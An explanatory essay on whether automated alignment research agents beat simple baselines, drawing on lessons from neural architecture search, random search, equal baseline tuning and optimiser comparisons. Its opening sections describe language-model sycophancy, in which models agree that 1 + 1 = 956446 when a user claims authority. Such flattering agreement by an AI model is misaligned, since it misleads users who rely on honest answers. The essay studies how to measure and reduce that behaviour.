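# Do automated alignment research systems beat simple baselines when evaluated fairly?

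## What automated alignment researchers do and what a fair test would compare

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. An alignment technique is a specific procedure for doing this, most often a way of training a language model a little further so that one unwanted behaviour becomes rarer. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that looks for such techniques. It proposes one, tests it and uses the score to choose what to try next. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer-term plan in which many copies of one generation of AI work with human researchers to figure out how to align the next, and people hand over a larger share of the research each time. How much to hand over depends on how good the agents are at research, so it matters whether a reported success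 is due to the agents.

One problem an alignment technique may have to fix is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to go along with a user's view even when it is wrong. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) asked a family of Google models whether they agreed that 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest disagreed nearly every time. When the researchers added a line in which the user claimed to be a mathematics professor and endorsed the sum, the models tended to agree.

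One remedy is consistency training, which Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested on several Google models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. The model first answers a plain question with two options, such as what 2 + 2 is. The researchers save its answer and write a second version of the question in which the user first mentions liking the wrong option. They then adjust the model's weights to make the saved answer a more probable reply to the second version. Nobody has to write the right answer, because the model's own answer to the plain question serves as the target. To test the training, Irpan and colleagues added wrong suggestions to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and counted how often the model chose the suggested answer. They also ran MMLU unaltered to check that the model had not become worse at answering questions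 in general.

Even this short recipe involves many choices. Someone has to pick the questions, the wording of the pressure and the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). Training could also make the sycophantic answer less likely while making the good answer more likely, which is roughly what direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative, does. A researcher who wants a better recipe changes some of these choices, retrains the model and checks the score, and an AAR takes over this work.

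### The search loop

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the steps more explicitly than most papers. Its automated alignment researchers (AARs) run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and work in teams of five, trying to fix one failure at a time in a small open model.

1. Propose. The agent reads a survey of earlier methods and a leaderboard of what the team has tried, searches the web, ranks a few ideas and writes up its favourite as a short paper with no results in it. One sycophancy proposal had the small model answer a question, challenged the answer with a stock "Are you sure?", generated one reply that stood firm and one that caved, and used DPO to make the firm reply more likely relative to the other.
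2. Train. Once a monitoring model has approved the code, the program trains the small model for about half an hour on one GPU.
3. Score. A separate evaluator runs three to five benchmarks and returns numbers. The agent never sees the test questions.
4. Select. The result goes on the leaderboard, and the best method so far is the one to beat.
5. Repeat. The agent starts a fresh session with a file of notes on what it has already tried, and carries on for up to 48 hours or until the scores stop rising.

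*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) uses a looser set-up. Nine agents each had a sandbox and access to a shared forum, a code store and a remote server that returned scores, and nobody prescribed an order of work. The agents still repeated the same cycle of proposing, training and scoring. This process is called hill-climbing, which means repeatedly changing the method and keeping the changes that raise the score.

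None of this began with language models. Neural architecture search (NAS) looks for good network structures, and hyperparameter optimisation (HPO) looks for good training settings. In Zoph and Le's *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a controller network writes out the description of an architecture, the system trains a network of that design, and the accuracy of this "child" becomes the reward that shifts the controller's next proposals. White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, a survey of the field, write the problem as

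$$\min_{a \in A} L_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_w L_{\text{train}}(w, a)$$

Here *A* is the set of available architectures and *a* is one of them. The right-hand side describes ordinary training, which finds the weights *w* that give architecture *a* the lowest error on the training data. The left-hand side describes the search, which finds the trained candidate with the lowest error on separate validation data. Training and search together must stay within a fixed amount of time or computing. The formula also describes an AAR's task if *a* is a way of training away sycophancy and the validation error is a sycophancy score.

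An AAR differs from a NAS or HPO system in *A*. A NAS or HPO system chooses from options that people wrote beforehand, while an AAR writes code, so its options include more or less anything a program can do within the rules. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on one task, training a small language model. The fixed version had 14 settings, including the number of layers (4 to 24), several learning rates and six attention patterns. The free version let a language model edit the training script directly. Both started from the same script and optimized the same score.

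### The terms of a comparison

The search space, *A* in the formula, is the set of candidates that a search may consider. Defining it involves a lot of human judgement that is easy to overlook. White and colleagues point out that a good architecture is easy to find in a small space built from hand-picked decisions, while a large space takes longer to search but leaves room for something new. An AAR's space looks unlimited by comparison, though Chen and colleagues restrict theirs by forbidding benchmark data and copying from a stronger model, and by limiting training to half an hour. The language model's tendency to propose similar methods narrows the space much further. In that study, 98% of the proposals on sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a 2023 approach by Wei and colleagues.

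The search budget is the computing time, language model calls, scored attempts and human hours that a search uses, so a comparison at "the same budget" must specify a unit. Ferreira and colleagues gave every method 24 hours of training on one GPU. Random search got through about 568 trials, while TPE, a classical optimiser, managed about 317. Random search completed more because over half of its settings ran out of memory and crashed within half a minute, and a crash still counted as a trial. The 24 hours also excluded the language models' inference time. Both choices are defensible, but a different unit would have changed what counted as an equal budget.

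A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the training examples. Changing it changes the score, sometimes by a lot. Ferreira and colleagues ran CMA-ES, another classical optimiser, three times, changing only the seed. All three runs started from an error of about 0.991. The best run reduced it to 0.9741, while the worst improved about half as much, to 0.9829. If a rival method had scored between those two figures, a single run of each method could have put either one ahead.

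A validation set is data used to score candidates and choose between them. An untouched test set has influenced no choices, and researchers score the method on it once, after they have fixed the method. Data described as held-out can still be validation data. Zoph and Le use that term for the data behind their reward, and the child networks never trained on it, but the reward steered the search. Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from the agents, then used it themselves to decide which of the leading methods to test further, so they call it a validation set for that choice. Their test was Petri, an automated audit in which one model probes another in conversation, and its scores played no part in the choice.

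The simple baseline is the plainest method that could explain a result. For a technique, this is a standard method that has been tuned well. Irpan and colleagues, for example, tried a range of learning rates for every method they compared, including the rivals. For a search over a fixed set of options, the baseline is random search, which draws candidates at random, scores each and keeps the best. Programs don't come from a fixed set, so Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, use repeated sampling instead. They give a language model the same task description repeatedly, never tell it how earlier attempts scored, and keep the best program.

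### Three questions that are easy to mix up

The claim that an AAR works can mean that its technique beats doing nothing, that its technique beats a well-tuned standard one, or that its search beats a simpler search with the same budget. Evidence for one of these is often not evidence for the next.

Some measures have one of the comparisons built in. Chen and colleagues report headroom closed, which is the gain over the untrained model divided by the largest gain possible. A method that closes 30% of the headroom has therefore beaten no intervention, but an off-the-shelf method might have closed 40%. The headline results add comparisons with people. In April, Wen and colleagues' agents recovered 97% of a performance gap. The best of four earlier methods, hand-tuned by two of the researchers, had recovered 23%. In August, Chen and colleagues' AARs beat one-shot proposals from experienced researchers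 on all seven failures for which such proposals had been collected. These results help show whether the techniques are good, but they don't compare one search with another.

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a small model keeps the right answer on 50% of questions where the user suggests a wrong one. An AAR uses 50 GPU-hours to try 100 methods, half an hour each. Its creators retrain the model with the best method, using five new seeds, and score it on an untouched test set. The five runs average 70% and range from 68% to 72%, so the method clearly improves on the original model's 50%.

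Next, a colleague takes ordinary consistency training, tries 20 combinations of learning rate and training data on the validation set, and tests the best one in the same way. It averages 71, so the new technique does not beat the standard one.

Then someone asks the AAR's own language model for a method 100 times, each time in a fresh conversation with no leaderboard or notes. They train each method for half an hour and keep the one with the best validation score, which averages 70 on the test set. A single search can be lucky, just as a single training run can, so they repeat both searches several times. The two still score about the same, so the AAR does not beat sampling its own model without feedback.

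So the answers are yes, no and no, but someone could still truthfully write in a press release that an AI agent had discovered a method that cuts sycophantic errors by 40%.

If consistency training had reached only 60, the answers would instead be yes, yes and no. The technique would be new and useful, and the team should certainly adopt it, but the search would deserve no particular credit. A developer with a sycophantic model to fix can stop after the second question, since the third matters only to people who want to know whether they have built a good researcher.

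The blind sampler has the same language model as the automated alignment researcher (AAR), including its knowledge of the published literature, the same rules about what counts as a method, and the same GPU-hours, but it doesn't learn from its own results. If the two score equally well, learning from results added nothing measurable, and the gain came from the model, the search space or the computing time. Further comparisons can separate these. Drawing methods at random from a fixed menu removes the language model. Comparing the average candidate with the best of 100 gives an idea of how much of the gain came from the number of attempts.

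Gideoni and colleagues report a case in which most of the improvement came from changing the search space. One of their tasks was to tighten a mathematical bound that stood at 0.3523, where lower is better. An elaborate system for evolving programs lowered it to 0.3521, and so did plain repeated sampling. The researchers then rewrote the problem by hand so that the programs searched a larger class of functions in a form that was easier to optimise, and every method reached 0.3482. This reformulation improved the bound roughly twenty times as much as any of the searches had. A paper that described only the elaborate system and its final bound would not have shown readers where the improvement came from.

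It is hard to judge the quality of the agents' research by reading through their work. In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a set of three case studies from Arcadia Impact, each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes written in dense jargon, and researchers who looked through them often formed wrong impressions.

Even if automated researchers only tie with the blind sampler, AI could still be useful for alignment research, since the sampler is itself an AI proposing alignment techniques. A tie would show that the useful part is the language model plus many attempts. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the April work, suggests that with enough cheap experiments, agents might "brute force" their way to findings that would otherwise take a researcher with unusually good judgement. If that is what happens, more GPUs and better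 benchmarks will help, but elaborate forums and memory files mostly won't. It would also be a reason for caution about giving agents problems where each experiment takes weeks, since brute force needs many attempts and a quick, trustworthy score for each.

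## How random search deflated early claims for architecture search

Neural architecture search started as brute force on a scale that few laboratories could afford. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le used 800 GPUs at once to train 12,800 networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The design they ended up with misclassified 3.65% of the test images, against 3.74% for the best human design of a similar kind. On Penn Treebank, a small body of text for testing language models, their best network reached a perplexity of 62.4, about 3.6 better than the previous record. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words that a model's predictions leave open, so lower is better.)

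White and colleagues say the search took two weeks, but Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, say it took 28 days and used 22,400 GPU-days. Their follow-up search took four days on 500 faster GPUs. The resulting network, NASNet, had an error rate of 2.4% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, it classified 82.7% of images correctly, 1.2 percentage points more than the best published human-designed network.

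People contributed more to these numbers than the word "automated" suggests. The best network straight from Zoph and Le's search had an error of 4.47%, which fell to 3.65% after they added 40 filters to every layer by hand. They also ran a grid search over the learning rate and other training settings after the architecture search. For NASNet, people fixed the overall layout in advance, and the search filled in only two small building blocks, called cells, which the network repeats many times.

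Both teams compared their method with random search. Zoph and Le included one plot, for Penn Treebank, in which their controller's best networks beat the best random ones. Zoph and colleagues found a gap of just over one percentage point on CIFAR-10, measured after only 20 epochs (passes through the training data), before the networks were fully trained. They noted that this gap was smaller than the earlier one and that random search was hard to beat.

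Hardly anyone could check the early claims when a single search took 2,000 GPU-days. Weight sharing reduced that to a few GPU-days. A weight-sharing method trains one large network that contains all the candidates as sub-networks, rather than training each candidate from scratch. It scores a candidate by switching on the relevant parts of the large network and using their existing weights. The usual points of comparison became two weight-sharing methods, ENAS, which kept a reinforcement-learning controller, and DARTS, which turns the choice between operations into adjustable numbers and tunes them by gradient descent.

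### Why random search is hard to beat

The case for random search as a baseline is older than neural architecture search. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) compared random search with grid search, which tries every combination of a few chosen values for each setting.

Suppose a network's accuracy depends heavily on the learning rate and hardly at all on the batch size, and there is money for nine training runs. A grid search over three learning rates and three batch sizes tests each learning rate three times and gets nearly the same accuracy each time, whereas random search tests nine different learning rates. If only a tenth of the learning-rate range gives good results, random search has a 61% chance of testing at least one good value, compared with about one in three for a grid with three evenly spaced values.

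Someone who knew that the batch size didn't matter could have used a grid of nine learning rates. Bergstra and Bengio argue that people usually don't know which settings matter. They tuned seven settings of neural networks on eight image datasets and estimated how much each setting affected the result. On each dataset, between one and four settings mattered. The learning rate always did, but the others depended on the dataset. For example, the number of hidden units mattered on one and the strength of the weight penalty on another. Eight random trials matched or beat an earlier study's grids, which had averaged 100 trials.

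Random search also has a guarantee that doesn't depend on the number of settings. If a share *v* of the search space is good enough, the chance that at least one of *T* random draws falls in it is

$$1 - (1 - v)^T$$

A random search has a 63% chance of finding at least one design in the best 1% of a space after 100 draws, and a 95% chance after 300. These odds are the same whether the space has two dimensions or fifty. A more sophisticated method has to beat them, and it has little room to improve on random search when the best 1% of designs are barely better than the average.

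The guarantee is less useful when good settings are much rarer than 1%. Bergstra and Bengio also tuned deep belief networks, an older type of model that is harder to tune and has up to 32 settings. Compared with an expert's mix of manual and grid search, 128 random trials did better on one dataset, equally well on four and worse on three, although the expert averaged only 41 trials. In *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2011), Bergstra and colleagues had already called random search unreliable for these models. Two methods that used earlier results to choose the next trial found significantly better settings than anyone had previously reported. It was therefore unclear whether architecture search would resemble these harder cases or the ones where random search worked well.

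### The same budget on Penn Treebank and CIFAR-10

The ENAS and DARTS papers included very limited comparisons with random search. The ENAS paper evaluated a single random architecture, and the DARTS paper evaluated 8 on Penn Treebank and 24 on CIFAR-10. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) gave random search about as much compute as DARTS and used the same search space.

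Li and Talwalkar tried two versions of random search. The first used early stopping. Every random architecture trained for one epoch, the best quarter trained for four times as long, and this selection repeated up to 300 epochs. Most of the computing therefore went to promising candidates, and the search evaluated more than 300 architectures on Penn Treebank in two GPU-days and more than 700 on CIFAR-10 in nine. The second version used weight sharing. It trained a large shared network by switching on a different random architecture for each batch of data, then used the shared weights to score thousands more random architectures and kept the best. Li and Talwalkar ran this four times, trained the four winners from scratch and took the best of those.

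| Method | Penn Treebank (test perplexity) | CIFAR-10 (test error, %) |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | 2.89 |
| ENAS, rerun by DARTS's creators | 58.6 | 2.91 |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76 ± 0.09 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78 ± 0.12 |
| Random search, as published by DARTS's creators | 59.4 | 3.29 ± 0.15 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03 ± 0.13 |
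| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85 ± 0.08 |
| The same, repeated with new seeds | 56.5 | 2.86 to 3.00 |

Lower is better in both columns. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over ten training seeds, except for ENAS, which has only a single best figure.

In the published results, DARTS beat random search on Penn Treebank by 3.7 points of perplexity. The lead fell to between 0.5 and 0.7 points when random search used early stopping and a similar budget. On CIFAR-10, it fell by about half, from 0.53 percentage points to 0.25. DARTS still led on both tasks, so its search probably helped, but most of its original margin on Penn Treebank came from giving random search only eight tries. None of the searches on Penn Treebank beat the best hand-designed network in Li and Talwalkar's comparison, which had a perplexity of 54.4.

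Some of Li and Talwalkar's own claims need the same scrutiny. They call the 55.5 a state-of-the-art result for NAS, but when they repeated the full procedure with new seeds they got 56.5, which is worse than DARTS and slightly worse than early stopping. They also write that early stopping does at least as well as ENAS on both tasks. On CIFAR-10, that claim compares the best of ten seeds, 2.85%, with ENAS's published 2.89%, but the ten seeds averaged 3.03%. They tried several configurations of the weight-sharing version before settling on one, and they describe scoring its CIFAR-10 candidates on the test set, which would bias the result in their favor. To their credit, they report all of this in the paper.

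Most other papers did not give readers enough information to find such problems. Li and Talwalkar reviewed 12 papers that had introduced new NAS methods at the leading machine-learning conferences since 2018 and found none exactly reproducible. Only six came with search code, and none of those included the random seeds. Li and Talwalkar also couldn't reproduce ENAS's published perplexity of 56.3 on Penn Treebank, even with the released final architecture and code. DARTS also came without seeds, but an independent run came close to its published results on both tasks.

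### Random sampling and random search

Papers on NAS have not always distinguished between two baselines that can both be called "random". Lindauer and Hutter (2019) define them in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*. Random sampling draws one architecture and returns it. This takes almost no time, and on average it scores as well as the average architecture in the space. Random search keeps the best of many draws, and it should get as much time as the method it is compared with.

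Lindauer and Hutter recommend running both random sampling and random search, because the two together show where a good score comes from. Random sampling involves no selection, so a high score comes from the search space and the training recipe. The improvement from random sampling to random search shows the value of many attempts, and only a gain beyond random search is evidence that a method learns from its results. In the invented sycophancy example, the blind sampler corresponds to random search, and a single unselected proposal would correspond to random sampling.

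Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, ran the sampling comparison, which they call random search. They ran ENAS, DARTS and NAO ten times each with different seeds and trained the winner of each run from scratch. As a baseline, they drew ten architectures at random from the same space and trained them the same way.

On Penn Treebank, the random architectures averaged a validation perplexity of 60.13, compared with 59.88 for ENAS, 60.61 for DARTS and 61.99 for NAO. Their results also varied less than those of the architectures the searches selected. On CIFAR-10, random architectures averaged 96.44% accuracy, compared with 96.62% for DARTS, 96.79% for ENAS and 96.86% for NAO.

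Yu and colleagues conclude that no method significantly outperforms random sampling, but their own significance tests don't quite support this. On CIFAR-10, ENAS and NAO have small but statistically significant advantages of about 0.4 percentage points. More accurately, two of the three methods found slightly better image classifiers than random sampling did, and none found better language models. These results are still poor, because random sampling requires no search and is a much weaker baseline than a random search with the same budget.

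### Why weight sharing misranks architectures

Scores can guide a search only if they put the candidates in roughly the right order. Yu and colleagues checked whether they do in a space of 32 recurrent networks, small enough to cover completely. They trained each network separately ten times to get a true ranking, then ranked all 32 again using shared weights.

They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Tau averaged −0.004 over ten runs, so the shared weights gave no information about which network was better. In a typical run, the top network in the shared-weights ranking was really the sixth best. Tau was higher for image networks, but it fell from 0.441 in the smallest search space to 0.195 in the largest.

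The likely reason is that all the candidates share the same weights. Each training step adjusts those weights to suit whichever candidate is active, and the next step adjusts them for another. The weights end up as a compromise, and a candidate scores well if it happens to work with them, so its score is a poor guide to how it would do with weights of its own. Consistent with this, the rankings got worse as more candidates shared weights.

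Li and Talwalkar used shared weights to pick the best of 2,000 architectures. If shared weights rank architectures as badly in the full-size space as in the small one, their procedure amounts to drawing four architectures at random and training all four properly, yet it roughly matched DARTS.

Yu and colleagues then removed weight sharing. They used NAS-Bench-101, a public table of about 423,000 small image networks with their measured accuracies, so a search can look up a network's score instead of training it. The best network that ENAS found in ten runs had an accuracy of 92.54% with shared weights and 94.04% with true scores from the table. NAO's best rose from 93.33% to 94.11%, and the best network in the table has 95.06%. So the search methods do learn when the scores are accurate.

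The paper also gives each method's probability of beating a random policy with the same budget, which rose from 0.07 to 0.90 for ENAS and from 0.62 to 0.92 for NAO. These numbers match the chance that the best of ten search runs outranks ten random draws, so each full search run is compared with a single draw. NAO's best network ranked 3,543rd in the table, so by the formula above, a random search that looked up 300 entries would have had a 92% chance of finding a better one. The experiment is good evidence against weight sharing, but it doesn't show that ENAS or NAO would beat random search with an equal number of lookups.

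### How much came from the training recipe

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, widened the comparison to eight search methods and five image datasets. For each method and dataset they ran the search eight times, drew eight random architectures from that method's own search space, and trained all of them with that method's own recipe. They report the relative improvement over the random architectures:

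$$RI = 100 \times \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{method}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{random}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{random}}}$$

Because the method and random search use the same search space and training recipe, comparing them isolates the contribution of the search.

On CIFAR-10, where most methods had been developed, the improvements ranged from −0.48% to 0.74%. The spread was wider on the other datasets, from −3.44% for ENAS to 2.87% for a DARTS variant called StacNAS, both on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version. In 13 of the 40 combinations, the search did worse than the average random architecture. Only PDARTS did better on all five datasets. Yang and colleagues suggest that the search methods' settings had been tuned on CIFAR-10 and didn't carry over to the other datasets, and they note that none of the papers had reported how long this tuning took.

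They then trained eight random architectures from DARTS's search space, first plainly and then with common tricks such as blanking out patches of the images, widening the layers and training for 1,500 epochs instead of 600. The tricks raised accuracy by more than 3 percentage points, while the largest gain from any search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. The best of the eight random architectures reached 98.15%, 0.25 points below the state of the art at the time.

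Results from different papers are very hard to compare. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random architectures from DARTS's space, which averaged 97.03% accuracy. Yu and colleagues' random architectures, from nominally the same space, had averaged 96.44%. Small differences in the code or the sampling rules probably explain the gap, but it is larger than the advantage of any search method in Yu and colleagues' experiment. A method tested in one laboratory could therefore beat a rival's published number by half a point for reasons unrelated to searching.

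### Searches that did beat random search

Architecture search has also beaten random search in well-run experiments. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, compared evolution, reinforcement learning and random search in NASNet's search space. Their evolutionary method keeps a population of 100 trained networks. At each step it picks 25 at random, copies the most accurate of these with one small random change, trains the copy and discards the oldest network in the population. The researchers used the same code for every method and ran each one five times. Each run trained 20,000 networks and took about a week on 450 GPUs.

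Evolution and reinforcement learning both beat random search, and evolution found good networks sooner than reinforcement learning did. When the researchers enlarged the best networks and trained them fully, the evolved ones were still more accurate than those from random search and took a similar amount of computation to run. This is much stronger evidence than a single plot because the researchers repeated the searches and trained the same number of networks for each method.

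Li and Talwalkar object that this random search didn't use early stopping, which can make random search many times faster. That is fair, though Real and colleagues point out that most such shortcuts could speed up evolution too. Random search also had nothing to tune, whereas Real and colleagues tried five configurations of evolution and eight learning rates for reinforcement learning before the main runs, and the 20,000 networks don't include that computing.

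The case for weight sharing is also stronger than the results on small datasets suggest. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (Bender, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared an improved weight-sharing method with random search on progressively larger search spaces for ImageNet and for COCO, a dataset for locating objects in photographs. Each method's performance varied by problem, but weight sharing was substantially better on some large, realistic tasks. This doesn't contradict *Evaluating the Search Phase*, which tested the versions of weight sharing in use in 2019.

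The results suggest that search is worthwhile when the space is large and varied, the scores are reliable and there is enough compute to learn from them. Many of the early claims came from spaces where there was little to gain from searching. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random architectures, and their accuracy ranged only from 96.18% to 97.56%, so a search in that space could not do much better or worse than random sampling.

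### The search space as the main result

The narrow range comes from human expertise. For NASNet, Zoph and colleagues chose the 13 available operations because they were already common in successful networks. They also decided how to stack the cells and set the number of cells and filters by hand. They called the design of the search space the main contribution of their paper, and took the strong performance of random search as a sign that they had designed it well.

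Yang and colleagues tested how much the choice of operations mattered in DARTS's search space by replacing the more efficient operations with plain convolutions, including an oversized 11 × 11 one. Random architectures built from this deliberately bad set were only 0.18 percentage points less accurate on average. The number of cells, which people choose, affected accuracy much more than the choice of architecture within the space. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the fixed layout and the training recipe, which were in place before any search began.

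An excellent final score is therefore weak evidence for a search method, even if the score is genuine. A network with 97% accuracy from DARTS's space might come from a clever search or from a single random draw. The same applies when a language model writes training code, because the prompt, the starting script and the model's knowledge of earlier papers play much the same role as a search space. Yang and colleagues recommend that anyone who introduces a new space train a few random candidates from it, which takes little compute, and publish the average and spread of their scores.

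## Tuning the comparison method as hard as the new one

When the baseline is an older technique rather than random search, its score depends on how carefully someone tuned it. People who invent a method often spend months adjusting its learning rate and other settings. They then run the older method with its published settings, which suited a different model or dataset, or copy its score from an earlier paper. Part of the resulting gap comes from the difference in tuning, but they report all of it as an advantage of the new method.

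Suppose Old and New are two names for the same training method. Across all reasonable settings, its scores form a bell curve with an average of 60% and a standard deviation of 4 points. A team tries 100 random settings for New and 5 for Old and keeps the best of each. On average, New's best setting scores 70.0% and Old's scores 64.7%. New scores higher in about 95% of such comparisons, because each of the 105 settings is equally likely to be the best and 100 of them were tried for New.

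The remedy is to give Old more runs. With 20 settings instead of 5, its best would average 67.5%, and the gap would shrink by more than half. Retraining both winners with fresh seeds or testing them on an untouched test set would not expose the problem, because New's winning settings really are better.

### Older methods after equal tuning

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tested the network that Zoph and Le's architecture search had produced for Penn Treebank. They compared its basic building block, the NAS cell, with two human designs: the LSTM, a standard network dating from 1997, and the recurrent highway network (RHN), a recent rival. The same automatic tuner chose the learning rate, weight decay and several other settings for each design. Tuning a single four-layer LSTM took about 1,500 trials.

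| Design | Best earlier published perplexity | After tuning, 24 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million weights) | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 |
| NAS cell | 62.4 (54 million) | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last place to first, improving by almost 11 points while the RHN improved by about 3. Melis and colleagues think the RHN's inventors had probably tuned it more thoroughly to begin with, and call this nearly unavoidable when people develop a new model.

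This doesn't quite show that the LSTM is the better design, because the winning LSTM had four layers and the NAS cell had only one. With one layer each, they scored 59.5 and 59.7. The researchers consider a difference reliable only if it is at least a full point, because scores vary between seeds. On a second, larger dataset, a one-layer LSTM beat the NAS cell, scoring 65.9 against 69.8. The search may have produced a cell that suited Penn Treebank in particular.

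In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven variants of generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images by training one network to fool another. They gave all but one variant the same architecture and tried 100 random settings of each on four datasets. They scored the images by FID, which measures how far they differ statistically from real ones. Repeating the study would take one GPU nearly seven years.

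"Are GANs Created Equal?" plotted the best score each GAN variant could be expected to reach after a given number of tuning trials, rather than reporting only its best score overall. A variant that looked bad could beat a good one if it got more trials, and with few trials the variants could not be reliably told apart. A claim that one GAN beats another therefore means little unless it comes with the number of trials each one got.

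Lucic and colleagues also concluded that no variant consistently outperformed an early version from the original GAN paper. Their results are slightly better for the newer methods than that conclusion suggests. One of them, WGAN, had a better average FID (lower is better) than the early version on all four datasets, although the difference on the easiest was negligible. On photographs of faces, the best newer variant reached 30.0 and the early version 55.0. So equal tuning removed many of the claimed differences, but not all.

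The most lopsided comparisons come from metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together so that people can search for them. Many papers reported that their method more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training objective from 2006. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, traced some of the low scores for older methods to a 2016 paper whose implementation used only a small fraction of the image pairs in each batch. The same paper tested another old method, the triplet loss, with a key setting at 1 when the best value was around 0.1. Later papers kept citing these scores instead of rerunning the old methods.

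Musgrave and colleagues gave each method 50 rounds of automatic tuning, then trained it ten times with the best settings. On a dataset of bird photographs, the contrastive loss ranked a matching image first 68.1% of the time, the highest rate of all 14 methods. The best newer method beat it by 3.7 percentage points on cars and 3.1 on products, so accuracy had improved somewhat in 13 years but had not come close to doubling.

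Even this comparison depended on the batch size, which the researchers fixed at 32 images. When they tried 256 on the bird photographs, a method called FastAP improved from worst to about average. Equal tuning can still be unfair if an untuned setting favors one method.

### Lion and the claims for faster optimisers

An optimiser is the rule for how far to move each weight at each step of training. The usual choice for language models is AdamW, which keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and of their squares. Training a large model can cost millions, so a better optimiser could save a lot of money. Researchers have announced many that they say are up to twice as fast.

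One of them, Lion, came from an automated search. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) wrote AdamW as a short program and used an evolutionary search to add, delete and alter its lines. They tested each candidate by training a small model for up to 20 minutes. The search used about 3,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip) and led to Lion after the researchers simplified the result somewhat. Lion keeps only one running average per weight and uses only the sign of its update, so every weight moves up or down by the same amount.

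The search itself had good baselines. The researchers ran a random search over programs and tuned the numerical constants in AdamW, giving each four times as much compute as the evolutionary search. The evolutionary search clearly beat both on the small tasks. In a separate test, the best of two million random programs was much worse than AdamW. Good programs are extremely rare in this space, unlike good architectures in DARTS's space, so random sampling was unlikely to find one.

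Whether Lion beats a well-tuned AdamW on large tasks is a separate question. Chen, Liang and colleagues reported that Lion needed as little as a fifth of the computation to train some image classifiers, and as little as half for language models. But they acknowledged that its advantage over AdamW was not statistically significant on some large language datasets.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested Lion and nine other optimisers against AdamW on language models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They started with the AdamW baseline, whose settings many earlier papers had taken from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. On a model of about 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, which is as large as the speed-up claimed for many of the new optimisers.

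They then tuned every optimiser by the same procedure. They changed one setting at a time over a grid of values, kept a new value only if it lowered the error by a set amount, and repeated this until no change helped. For larger models they retuned only the settings whose best values shifted with size, and for the largest they extrapolated those values from a fitted curve. They measured a new optimiser's speedup over AdamW as the amount of text AdamW would need to reach the same error, divided by the amount the new optimiser needed.

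No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Lion ranged from at most 5% slower than AdamW to slightly faster, and did relatively worse as models grew. The fastest optimisers were methods such as Muon and Soap, which treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting each weight separately. Their speed-up over AdamW shrank from 1.3 or 1.4 times on the smallest models to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon no longer improved average accuracy on a set of standard tests (67.0%, against 67.2% for AdamW). The Soap paper, one of the few to tune AdamW independently, had reported a speed-up of 1.4 times, which was much closer to these results than most papers' claims were.

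Lion was not a faster way to train language models in this comparison, but that doesn't refute everything in the Lion paper. Wen, Hall and colleagues tested only language models, and the largest savings the paper claimed were for images. Lion also uses less memory than AdamW, which a speed comparison doesn't measure.

Running both methods with identical settings is unfair if they work best with different ones. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that Lion worked best with a weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights during training) of about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value would handicap at least one of them. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, measured how much a shared setting can distort a comparison. A new schedule for Muon's weight decay used a third less computing than the ordinary version when both had the same setting. That setting was about four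 times too high for the new schedule and about five times too high for the ordinary one. After Xin tuned both, the saving fell to about 3%.

The shared-settings problem can also hurt the new method. *Muon in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports results for Muon with learning rates that other researchers had tuned for AdamW, so it describes those results as a lower bound.

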